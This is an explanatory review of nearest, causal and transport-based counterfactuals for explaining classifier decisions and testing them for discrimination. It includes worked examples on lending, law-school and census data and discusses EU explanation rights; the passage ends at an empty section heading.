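# Nearest, causal and transport-based counterfactuals in explaining classifiers and testing them for discrimination

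## Two counterfactual questions about a classifier

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the applicant had earned more, the bank would have lent her the money." Computer scientists use counterfactuals both to explain automated decisions and to test them for discrimination. These decisions usually come from a classifier, a program that takes a description of a case, made up of features such as income, age and years of work, and assigns the case to one of a few classes, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". Developers fit most classifiers to large sets of past cases, and the resulting rule is often too complicated for anyone to read. One can still change the features of a case and see whether the decision changes.

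The difficulty is knowing what to alter. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024) give a small example using the weights and heights of 260 women and 247 men. They ask what weight and height Bob, who weighs 80 kg and is 190 cm tall, would have had if he had been a woman. The quickest method, an attribute swap, changes only the entry for gender and so gives a woman of 190 cm and 80 kg. They instead compute a transport map, which matches the men to the women so that paired people are as similar as possible while the women's whole distribution of weights and heights is reproduced. The map sends Bob to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg.

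The two answers therefore differ by 13 cm and 21 kg before any classifier is involved. The swap holds Bob's height at 190 cm, which assumes that his height has nothing to do with his being a man. That is false of almost any population, though the swap can look cautious because it adds nothing to the record. In the lecture slides *From structural to optimal transport counterfactuals*, De Lara (2022) lists the swap as "assumption free" but two lines later objects, more accurately, that it implies gender and height are independent.

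The figure of 177 cm for Bob also depends on the sample, since another set of women would give him another counterpart. The counts match a teaching dataset that Heinz, Peterson and colleagues (2003) described in *Exploring Relationships in Body Dimensions*: 247 men and 260 women, mostly in their twenties and early thirties, all of whom exercised for several hours a week. The researchers measured them at two Californian institutions and in dozens of the state's fitness clubs, and warned that the group was not a random sample of any population.

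The choice between edited and matched people matters when testing a classifier. Suppose an employer screens applicants by height, weight and gender. A woman with Bob's measurements may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the cases in the data. Training did not constrain the classifier's output on such an input, so that output is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves in real use. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) give this as a main reason for preferring matched people to edited ones in *FlipTest*, their method for testing classifiers with transport maps. Swapping only the recorded gender does show whether the classifier's output depends directly on it. But if the employer has left gender out of the features, the swap cannot change any decision, so the test is uninformative.

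### Varying the decision, varying the person

Bob's case concerns what would follow from a change of group. Much of the research on counterfactuals in machine learning instead looks for the changes that would produce a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine a lender that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing to know how the classifier works internally. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) classes them as answers to "why not" questions, such as why she did not get the loan.

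In the explanation question, the enquirer fixes the decision she would have liked and looks for a change in the features that produces it. In the fairness question, she fixes a different group and looks at the resulting decision, for example whether the lender would have refused her had she been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this into a criterion that a decision is fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to another demographic group. Wachter and colleagues noted that this criterion requires the decision to stay the same under the counterfactual, whereas they looked for counterfactuals in which it differs.

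A changed decision therefore means something quite different in each case. For the explanation question it is the condition of success. Many classifiers will turn a refusal into an approval if one raises the income far enough, and locating the point where this happens accuses nobody of anything. For the fairness question the changed decision is the finding, and possibly evidence of discrimination. (Only possibly: as Black and colleagues point out, the employer or lender may have a justification, such as business necessity, for the features that produced the difference.)

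The two questions also have different standards for a good answer. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists what researchers usually want from a counterfactual explanation: it should change the outcome, contain realistic values, stay close to the original case and alter only what the person can feasibly modify. The last requirement serves recourse, meaning the actions by which someone can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and it normally rules out changing race or sex. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* records a convention of calling a counterfactual "fair" when it does not refer to protected features. The fairness question, however, requires a counterfactual that changes a protected feature.

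The literature is easy to misread because it uses "counterfactual" for both questions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) separates them, and classes well-known explanation tools such as DiCE and FACE as methods for recourse rather than fairness auditing. Other work makes the distinction less clear. CERTIFAI, a tool from 2020, includes a "counterfactual fairness measure", but according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) this is an average distance that involves counterfactual explanations within a demographic group. It has little to do with the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, and a classifier could do well on one and badly on the other.

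The fairness question, how the classifier would have treated the applicant as a man, also requires an unstated decision about what else in the application would have been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) takes a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of a loan and considers whether the figure would have been the same for a woman. If one ignores the connections between the features, one changes only the gender entry and reads off the new probability. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to individual fairness, the older rule that similar people should receive similar predictions. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, likewise says of a university applicant that the counterfactual woman differs from the actual man in gender and in whatever gender has causally affected.

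### Proxies and group rates

Gender in these examples is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which discrimination is restricted. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given. The simplest policy, which they call fairness through unawareness, is to delete the protected attribute from the features. This often fails because the remaining features can include proxies, which are correlated with the protected attribute and let a classifier treat groups differently without using it.

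Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour will therefore charge that race more on average, even though its members are no riskier to insure. An attribute swap would not detect this, because the pricing formula does not use race.

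Car colour is an easy case, because its correlation with race has nothing to do with accidents. Work experience is harder. Black and colleagues discuss an invented hiring dataset in which both hair length and work experience correlate with gender. Statistics can show whether a feature is a proxy, but not whether using it is acceptable. Few people would defend hiring by hair length, while an employer can often defend hiring by experience. That defence weakens if women have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them.

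Auditors have mostly looked for unequal treatment by comparing rates between groups. Demographic parity holds when the groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, allows these rates to differ, but only because the groups differ in the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. In lending, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must applicants who would default.

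Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight approves only the people who would repay. This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, since the lender approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To approve 50 of each, the lender would have to refuse ten men who would have repaid and lend to ten women who would not, which would violate equalized odds.

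Neither criterion refers to any particular person. A lender could approve the right number of women while turning down well-qualified women and accepting weaker ones in their place. Black and colleagues argue that a classifier can pass such audits and still behave unfairly towards individuals or whole subgroups. They add that an auditor can learn little from an aggregate rate about how a disparity arises. The fairness question is appealing largely because it is about one person at a time.

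### Similar worlds and altered mechanisms

Two accounts of counterfactuals underlie the methods. The philosopher David Lewis, in work from 1973 that both Wachter and colleagues and De Lara and colleagues draw on, judged a counterfactual by the possible world most similar to ours in which its first half is true. "Had Bob been a woman, she would have been 177 cm tall" is true if she is 177 cm tall in that world. The answer depends on what counts as similar, and Wachter and colleagues observe that philosophers have long debated measures of distance between worlds without reaching consensus. If similarity means keeping Bob's measurements, the woman is 190 cm tall, but if it means keeping the way height varies with sex, she is shorter.

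Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, explained counterfactuals in terms of mechanisms. One describes how each variable arises from its causes, then intervenes by replacing the mechanism behind a single variable with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged. To find how tall Bob would have been as a woman, one sets his gender to "woman", keeps his background factors the same, and recomputes his height using the mechanism that produces it.

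Intervening in this way differs from looking at the women in the data, who happened to exercise regularly and to be within reach of the measurers. Bob, as a woman, might never have gone to a gym. De Lara and colleagues stress that the distribution after an intervention need not equal the distribution observed in the group, so one needs a causal model to work it out.

Wachter and colleagues draw on both accounts. They speak of the "closest possible world", which is Lewis's idea, but compare their procedure to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" rather than to Lewis's "miracles", the small violations of natural law by which his alternative worlds diverge from ours. However, their procedure changes the classifier's inputs, so it requires no knowledge of what causes income or anything else in the world.

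### Three constructions

Researchers build counterfactuals about classifiers in three main ways. A nearest counterfactual instance is the case most similar to a given person, by a chosen distance, that receives a different decision. It answers the explanation question. A causal counterfactual is the set of features the person would have had after an intervention on the protected attribute. Computing it requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable arises. A transport counterpart is the member of another group, or the mix of members, that a transport map matches to the person. Causal counterfactuals and transport counterparts are both used to answer the fairness question, though Black and colleagues say explicitly that their matching does not aim to show a causal link between the protected attribute and the decision. The attribute swap is cruder than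 any of these. De Lara's slides label it "nearest counterfactual instance", which is confusing because a swap fixes the new group and leaves the decision open, while a search for the nearest instance fixes the new decision and leaves the group open.

Both the nearest-instance search and the transport map use similarity, and De Lara and colleagues trace the transport version back to Lewis too. The two methods have different constraints. The search minimises the distance from one person to a point on the other side of the decision, regardless of anyone else's result. Optimal transport minimises the total distance over all pairs of people and counterparts at once, and the counterparts together must reproduce the other group's entire distribution.

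A small example shows the effect of the second constraint. Three men are 170, 180 and 190 cm tall, and three women are 160, 170 and 180 cm. If each man were matched with the woman nearest to him in height, the two taller men would share the tallest woman and the shortest woman would have no partner. A transport map has to use all three women. The matching with the smallest total squared height difference pairs them by rank, 170 with 160, 180 with 170 and 190 with 180, for a total of 300. Matching the two shorter men with women of their own height would leave the tallest man with the shortest woman, for a total of 900. The 180 cm man therefore gets a 170 cm counterpart, even though the data include a woman of exactly his height.

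Requiring a low total cost is one way to choose among the infinitely many maps that can link two continuous distributions, as De Lara and Ganassali (2025) note in *What is a good matching of probability measures?* This choice does not involve the classifier, so an auditor can compute Bob's counterpart from the measurements of men and women alone, and it stays the same whichever classifier she tests. The nearest counterfactual instance for a refused applicant, by contrast, depends on the classifier's decision boundary and can change each time the lender retrains the classifier.

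## How a nearest counterfactual instance is found

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses the example of a bank that lends to anyone whose annual salary plus five times their account balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is refused because her total is only $200,000. She would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000, a balance of $30,000, or any of countless combinations of smaller increases in both. A method for finding the nearest counterfactual instance has to choose among these changes. When the classifier is a neural network, the method also has to find them, because nobody can read the decision boundary off the network's weights.

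### Searching with the classifier held fixed

Wachter and colleagues borrow the machinery that developers already use for training. In training, a developer holds the past cases fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known results. To find a counterfactual she holds the weights fixed and adjusts the case. The problem to solve is

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

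Here x is the person's actual features, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the classifier's score for the candidate, y′ the target score, and d a distance. The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes distance from the person's actual features. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second.

The bank's rule shows why λ has to grow. If the applicant's total is measured in thousands of dollars and each $20,000 of extra salary counts as a distance of 1, the minimum at λ = 0.001 is to change nothing, because a rise in salary adds at least as much distance as it saves in penalty. At λ = 0.01 the minimum is a rise of $22,500, which leaves her $2,500 short of the total she needs for the loan, and at λ = 0.1 she is $250 short. Maximising over λ forces the score to meet the target exactly, because the penalty for any miss grows without limit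 as λ grows. In practice Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

They ran the search with ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seems to work equally well. Such algorithms follow the slope of the objective downhill, so whoever runs the search needs the classifier's slopes, which an outsider who sees only the decisions does not have. The phrase "without opening the black box" in the paper's title is therefore true only for the person who receives an explanation.

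Going downhill can also end in a local minimum, a point better than everything near it but not the best overall. Starting from many random values of x′ and keeping the best result makes a poor answer less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists.

### Measuring distance

The search will return whatever the distance makes cheap. As a first choice, to be refined for each task, Wachter and colleagues suggest

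d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This is the L1 or Manhattan distance, which adds up the size of the change in each feature k, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. For five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £69,000, nearly all of it due to the £200,000 income. Scaling by the MAD therefore treats a £5,000 rise as a substantial change, while scaling by the standard deviation would make it trivial.

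Minimizing the L1 distance tends to change few features because each further unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to the distance. Suppose the MAD is $20,000 for salary and $2,000 for the balance. Raising salary by one MAD then adds $20,000 to the applicant's total, while raising the balance by one MAD adds $10,000, since the balance is multiplied by five. Splitting the increase between the two would make the distance larger, so the nearest counterfactual raises only salary, by $25,000, at a distance of 1.25.

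Squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of the changes, gives a different answer. Small changes are now very cheap and large ones expensive, so it pays to spread the change around. The nearest counterfactual becomes $20,000 more salary and $1,000 more in the bank, at a cost of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, compared with about 1.56 for salary alone. With two features the difference is slight, but with fifty, squared distance can produce an explanation that alters all of them a little, which is hard to communicate. (For a classifier with a curved boundary, the L1 distance makes short explanations likely rather than certain.)

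The scaling of the distance matters as much as its form. Karimi and colleagues note that the applicant needs a 33% rise in salary or a 20% rise in her balance. With the same applicant and classifier, the bank will tell her to save more if it measures distance in percentages, but to earn more if it uses the MADs assumed above.

The MAD also fails for yes-or-no features that fewer than half of the people in the data have. The median is then "no", and because most people are at the median, the MAD is zero. The formula would divide by zero, so the developer has to choose a weight for that feature by hand. Membership of a racial minority is usually such a feature, so the weight that determines how readily race changes in a counterfactual may be a choice that nobody recorded.

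### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a reduced version of a data set about American law students. The task is to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the entrance exam (LSAT). Fairness researchers, including Kusner and colleagues, use these data because classifiers trained on them show bias against black students.

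The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The paper reports that it has 941 weights, to illustrate how hard even a small network is to explain, but three inputs and two such layers would give 521, counting the constant terms. Three hidden layers would give 941. The network's scores are normalised so that 0 is the average. For each of five students, the method searched for the smallest change that would bring the predicted score to 0.

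The data code white as 0 and black as 1, but the search treated race as an ordinary number. With unscaled squared distance, it returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, none of which is a valid code. Capping race between 0 and 1 would remove the negative values but leave the fractions. The researchers instead clamped race by running the search once with it fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer counterfactual. The table gives the clamped results for the three distances they compared, and the counterfactual student is white in all of them.

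| Student | Recorded GPA and LSAT | Predicted score | Squared distance, unscaled | Squared distance, scaled by standard deviation | L1 distance, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 3.1, 39.0 | 0.17 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 3.7, 48.0 | 0.54 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, black | 3.3, 28.0 | −0.77 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4, black | 2.4, 28.5 | −0.83 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
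| 5, white | 2.7, 18.3 | −0.57 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Clamping race does not keep the other features realistic. The unscaled distance still gives the second student a GPA of −1.6 and the fifth a GPA of 8.4, because GPA spans only a few points while the LSAT spans dozens. Lowering the second student's GPA to −1.6 and her LSAT to 45.9 gives a squared distance of about 32, whereas leaving her GPA alone and lowering her LSAT to 32.4 gives about 243. Dividing by the standard deviation brings every GPA back into a sensible range but still changes all five. With the L1 distance, no student's GPA changes.

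Wachter and colleagues then expressed the L1 results as sentences. The first student would have had an average predicted score with an LSAT of 34.0, the second with 32.4 and the fifth with 34.9. The third and fourth, who are black, would have had one with LSATs of 33.5 and 35.8 respectively if they had also been white. Only these two students' counterfactuals changed race, which the researchers take as evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on it. That pattern appears only after clamping, because in the unclamped runs the race value drifts for white students too. However, the recorded data also support the researchers' conclusion. The fifth student, who is white, has a lower GPA and a much lower LSAT than the third, but the network still predicts a better grade for the fifth.

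The first two students are above average, so their counterfactuals describe how much worse they would have had to do in the exam, which nobody would take as advice. The search finds the nearest case with a given score, so whether the result is useful to the person depends on the score chosen.

In a second test, the researchers used eight medical features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, to predict the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage. They looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, this time limiting every feature to the range found in the training data. The three explanations they print each change one or two features. One woman, for example, would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. Her score is not exactly 0.5 because the search stops once the score is close enough to the target.

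### Plausible values and the choice of solver

Clamping and capping are repairs to a search that had no information about which cases can exist. Karimi and colleagues make the requirement part of the problem:

minimise dist(x′, x)  subject to  h(x′) ≠ h(x)  and  x′ ∈ P

Here h gives the decision itself rather than a score, so the penalty term and λ are not needed, and any case with a different decision qualifies. P is the plausibility set, the cases one is prepared to count as realistic. One can restrict P to cases x′ in which race is 0 or 1 and GPA lies on the actual scale. One can also require x′ to fall in a region where the data are dense, which rules out combinations of values that are each possible but rarely occur together.

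Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausible counterfactuals, which are believable, from feasible ones, which the person could achieve. A white student with an LSAT score of 33.5 is plausible, but a black student cannot act on an explanation that requires a change of race. Methods for recourse therefore add constraints on which features may change and in which direction.

Several families of solver address this problem, and they differ in the classifiers they can handle and in how sure one can be of the answer:

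- Gradient methods, like the one Wachter's group used, suit neural networks and other classifiers with smooth outputs. They can stop at a local minimum.
- Mixed-integer linear programming handles numerical and yes-or-no features together. A solver that runs to completion proves its answer optimal, but only for classifiers that one can write as linear constraints.
- Shortest-path methods connect similar people in the data into a graph and look for a route to someone with the desired decision. The counterfactual is then a real case, although a closer one may exist that nobody in the data happens to match.
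- Growing-spheres methods sample points at increasing distances from the person until one gets a different decision. Sampling can miss a closer point.
- Genetic algorithms repeatedly alter and recombine candidate cases, keeping the better ones. They need only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider can use them, but they offer no proof of closeness.
- Satisfiability solvers translate the classifier and the constraints into logical formulas and test whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance.

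In their review of these families, Karimi and colleagues mention a guarantee of closeness only for the satisfiability solvers. The lack of a guarantee matters in an audit because a gradient search may return a counterfactual that changes race when a closer one does not, or one that leaves race unchanged when a closer one changes it. None of the guarantees concerns the world outside the classifier. The basic formulation leaves out how a change in one feature would affect the others, which is Karimi and colleagues' main complaint.

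Newer work has added constraints and purposes to this formulation of the nearest-instance search more than it has replaced it. The requirements in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) amount to the same problem stated in words. The recourse tools DiCE and FACE also belong to families listed above, since DiCE in its original form is a gradient method and FACE is a shortest-path method.

### Several answers, and a relation to adversarial examples

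Even an exact solver may not single out one explanation, because two counterfactuals can be equally close and many more will be nearly as close. Wachter and colleagues doubt that the closest is always the most helpful, since it may concern something the person cannot change while a slightly more distant one concerns something she can. They recommend giving several diverse counterfactuals, which they get from the random restarts already in their search, because searches that start in different places often end in different minima. This leaves the variety to chance, whereas DiCE searches for a whole set at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between its members.

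Someone has to decide which of these counterfactuals the applicant sees. A lender that does not want to discuss a feature could make it less likely to appear in explanations by giving it a heavy weight in the distance, and every explanation would still be true of the classifier. Showing a diverse set of counterfactuals makes this harder, provided the lender does not also choose the set.

The same mathematics is used to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. DeepFool, a well-known method, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name", and it is one reason they could rely on efficient existing algorithms.

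They see two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Work on adversarial examples has mostly favoured small changes to many pixels, whereas an explanation needs noticeable changes to a few features. Altered images also appear to lie slightly outside the space of real images, which would explain how a barely visible change produces a completely different label. Such a counterfactual would be close to the original but would explain nothing, because no photograph will ever look like it. They conclude that the counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close, and they do not consider the method reliable for images until someone can describe what real images have in common. A GPA of 8.4 is the same failure, but it is easy to spot in a table of three columns. In a table with hundreds of columns, an impossible combination could easily go unnoticed,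 and it would then reveal a weakness in the classifier more than a reason for its decision.

### The legal demand for explanations

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind, shortly before it took effect in 2018. They argued that it contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" occurs only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they read this as requiring only a general overview of the system.

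They therefore proposed that organisations go beyond what the law required and offer counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had taken part. A counterfactual discloses no source code and no other person's data, so it poses little threat to trade secrets. It can also help someone contest a decision. An applicant who learns that her income was the obstacle can check whether the lender recorded it correctly, without going through the rest of her file. For people who want to reapply later, the researchers suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who met the terms of their counterfactual within a set period, since retraining the model could otherwise make the explanation obsolete.

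The law has since moved towards them. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

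One paragraph of the judgment comes very close to the proposal of 2017. It states that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This permits a counterfactual explanation without requiring one. The paragraph does not mention the nearest variation or any measure of distance, so the organisation still makes the choices described above. A very short counterfactual may also not satisfy the judgment's preceding paragraph, which requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the system used. A law student given a sentence about only her LSAT score would not learn that the network also used her race. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling.

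Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, which covers only solely automated decisions, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions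 effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article will probably have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act a few days earlier, did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. Because the Article 86 right depends on that classification, one can argue either that the right exists now or that it has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

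The amendments also limit how the Act applies to older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the classification rules apply, the Act will bind its operators only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present scoring system unchanged may therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, but the GDPR already requires one if the system makes decisions without human involvement.

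## Reading nearest counterfactuals for signs of discrimination

A counterfactual explanation covers one applicant's case, but an auditor can collect the explanations for everyone a lender has refused and compare them. The auditor may find that some explanations mention race, or that women would have to change more than men to be accepted. Researchers have turned several such comparisons into tests for discrimination. The tests need no causal model, which makes them easy to run but limits what they can establish.

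### When the protected attribute is among the changes

Wachter and colleagues state the basic rule. If a person's nearest counterfactual changes her race, the classifier's treatment of her depends on race. If the counterfactual doesn't change her race, the treatment may or may not depend on it.

If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the classifier treats two applicants who differ only in race differently. Suppose the nearest counterfactual for a refused black applicant is a white applicant with a higher salary. A black applicant with that same higher salary is closer to the original applicant, because only one feature has changed, so she would be the nearest counterfactual if the classifier approved her. The classifier must therefore refuse her, even though it approves the white applicant with the same salary. The argument requires a distance that grows with every feature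 changed and a search that has found the true minimum. A gradient search or a genetic algorithm may have missed it, but the auditor can check with one query, by restoring the original race in the counterfactual and seeing whether the classifier refuses that applicant.

The example of the bank that adds five times an applicant's balance to her salary shows why the second half holds. Suppose the bank also deducts $10,000 from every minority applicant's total, and the applicant who was $25,000 short belongs to a minority. She now needs $35,000 more in salary, which is a distance of 1.75 if the MAD for salary is $20,000. If she were white, she would need only $25,000 more, a distance of 1.25 plus whatever distance the developer assigns to a change of race. If that added distance is above 0.5, the counterfactual that changes only her salary is nearer. The bank then tells her to earn $35,000 more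 without mentioning race, although $10,000 of that sum is due to her race.

Recourse tools usually forbid changes to race. This has the same effect as making the distance between races infinite, so the explanation cannot mention race. If the classifier favours white applicants, a refused white applicant's explanation would not mention race either, because changing his race would move him further from approval.

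The absence of race from a counterfactual explanation is the weakest evidence against discrimination when the classifier doesn't receive race as an input, because a counterfactual can only change the classifier's inputs. For example, if an insurer doesn't use race but charges more for red cars, its explanations will mention the car and not race, however much more people of one race pay.

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, built a test for individuals on the same idea. They search for a refused person's nearest counterfactual twice, once with race or gender fixed and once with it free to change, and compare the "fitness" of the results, defined as 1 divided by the distance. They used the Adult data, a standard set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and report results for three of 100 people with an unfavourable prediction.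 Letting race change raised the first person's fitness from 0.63 to 0.87, so the distance fell from about 1.59 to 1.15. Letting gender change raised the second person's fitness from 0.41 to 0.62. The third person's fitness stayed at 0.81 when race could change, which the researchers take as evidence that the model had treated that person fairly.

Wachter and colleagues warn against the last inference. If the bank's developer added 0.6 to the distance for a change of race, both searches would return the $35,000 rise at a distance of 1.75, and the bank would pass the test even though it deducts money for race.

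### How far each group is from approval

Wachter and colleagues doubt that explanations of individual decisions are the best way to find systematic bias, and expect large-scale statistics to do better. One response is to compute statistics from the explanations themselves. Sharma and colleagues define the burden on a group g as

Burden(g) = average of d(x, x′) over the refused members of g

where x′ is each person's nearest counterfactual. On the Adult data they find a greater burden on people recorded as "Black" or "Other" than on the remaining racial groups, and suggest that the model may be unfair to both.

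An average over refused people leaves out how many people the lender refused. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, imagine two groups of equal size in which a classifier refuses 100 people and 1,000 people respectively. If reaching approval costs 0.1 on average in both, the burdens are equal, though ten times as many people in the second group have to bear the cost. They propose instead

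expected cost = (average cost among the refused) × (1 − approval rate)

With 2,000 people in each group, this gives 0.005 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Applied to a classifier designed to equalise the cost of recourse, the formula showed a large gap between two groups that had looked almost equal, because the classifier refused far more people in one of them.

A group's burden, the average distance from approval among its refused applicants, can fall even when a lender treats the group worse. Suppose a lender refuses ten of 100 women, each at a distance of 2 from approval, and then starts refusing ten more who are only 0.2 away. The women's burden drops from 2 to 1.1, while their expected cost, which averages over all 100 women and counts approved women as zero, rises from 0.2 to 0.22.

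Barrainkua and colleagues also use a measure called social burden, which counts only the people who deserved approval:

social burden = (average cost among qualified people refused) × (1 − true positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier approves. Someone who would have repaid a loan but must earn more to get it bears the burden of the lender's mistake. An auditor can seldom compute this rate for a real lender because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

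*FaiR-N* (2020), which presents a way of training neural networks to even out burdens, already assigns approved people a burden of zero, so its averages reflect refusal rates. It also points out that the measure is close to an older one, demographic parity. Equal burdens would be the same as demographic parity if every refusal counted as 1, whatever the distance.

Burden therefore shares a weakness of demographic parity. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and considers nothing else. If the women it refuses earn £20,000 on average and the men £25,000, the women's burden is twice the men's, even though the lender applies the same threshold to both. The difference may be a reason to question the use of income, but it does not show that the classifier treats women and men with the same finances differently.

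Distance is also not the same as effort. Barrainkua and colleagues compare advice to earn $500 more a month with advice to stay in stable employment for another 24 months. The second is much harder for someone in precarious work. *FACEGroup* (2024) adds that a group's average can hide subgroups for whom approval is far more difficult.

### Which features change for each group

Burden gives the size of a disparity without its source. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, look at the content of the explanations instead. They train a model without the protected attribute and then, for each refused person, change one feature at a time to see whether that alone brings approval. For numerical features they try the value at each decile, and for categories up to ten common values. For each feature j and group g they compute

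CoF(j, g) = (refused members of g for whom changing j alone brings approval) / (all refused members of g)

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

They illustrate this with ten invented pupils, five girls and five boys, and a rule that fails anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. Four girls fail, all of them only because of their school, so CoF for school is 4/4. Three boys fail: one because of his school, one because of his IQ, and one for both reasons, so that no single change would help him. The boys' CoF for school is 1/3, and PreCoF is 2/3. The pupils' hobbies are more closely tied to gender than their schools are. An established method for separating explainable from unexplained disparity would attribute the whole gap in pass rates to hobbies, even though the rule does not use them. PreCoF for hobbies is zero, because changing a feature that the model does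 not use cannot change its decision.

Among the real datasets, the clearest result came from a model trained to predict reoffending from records of young offenders in Catalonia. With foreign status among the features, the share of people predicted not to reoffend was 17.5 percentage points lower for foreigners than for locals. The paper reports a gap of 11.9 points without that feature, but the two rates printed beside this figure, 81.2% and 75.2%, differ by only 6.0. PreCoF then identified "national group", an obvious proxy for foreign status, as the feature that appeared disproportionately often in foreigners' explanations. Removing that as well reduced the gap to 1.0 point, while accuracy fell from 72.4% to 70.8%.

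On the Adult data, PreCoF picked out marital status, but removing it narrowed the gap between men and women only from 17.1 points to 16.8. The likely reason is that the model still had another proxy for sex, a family relationship feature with "husband" as one of its values.

The measure also mixes up a feature's influence with a group's distance from the decision boundary, as Goethals and colleagues acknowledge. In COMPAS, a set of records on US criminal defendants, every feature came up more often for defendants who were not African-American, because they were closer to the boundary and a single change was more often enough. An African-American defendant who needed two changes did not count towards any feature. PreCoF can therefore miss a proxy when the group the proxy harms is also furthest from a favourable decision.

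Goethals and colleagues deliberately don't require counterfactuals to be plausible, though designers of explanations usually do. If every man in a hiring dataset is tall and every woman short, a method restricted to realistic cases can never show that a woman would have got the job had she been taller, which an auditor needs to know. The researchers also test every feature, because a developer who can choose among many true explanations can make an unfair model look fair.

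### Counterfactuals that resemble another group

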